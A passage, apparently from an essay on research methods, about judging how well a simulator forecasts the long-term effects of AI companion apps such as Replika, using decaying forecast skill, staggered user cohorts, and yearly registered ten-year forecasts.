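A skill of 0 means the simulator adds nothing. If skill is 0.20 for forecasts one year ahead and 0.10 for forecasts two years ahead, and keeps halving, it will be close to 0.01 by the fifth year. If skill stays at 0.20, the ten-year forecast deserves more weight, although something that does not matter until the seventh year, such as wanting children, could still make it wrong.

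Recruiting people at different stages of use would provide some of the later evidence sooner. Following new users, three-year users and six-year users for three years each would cover nine years of companionship by the end of 2029. But the six-year users began with Replika in about 2020, and both they and their software differ from the 25-year-old and the software she uses. The developer can check whether new users, by their third year, resemble the three-year users at recruitment. If they don't, joining the three segments into one nine-year record would be misleading.

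The developer should register the ten-year forecast now anyway, and add a new one each year from the best available model. By the time the woman answers in 2036, the first simulator will be ten years out of date, but comparing all ten forecasts with her answer would show how early it could have been predicted.
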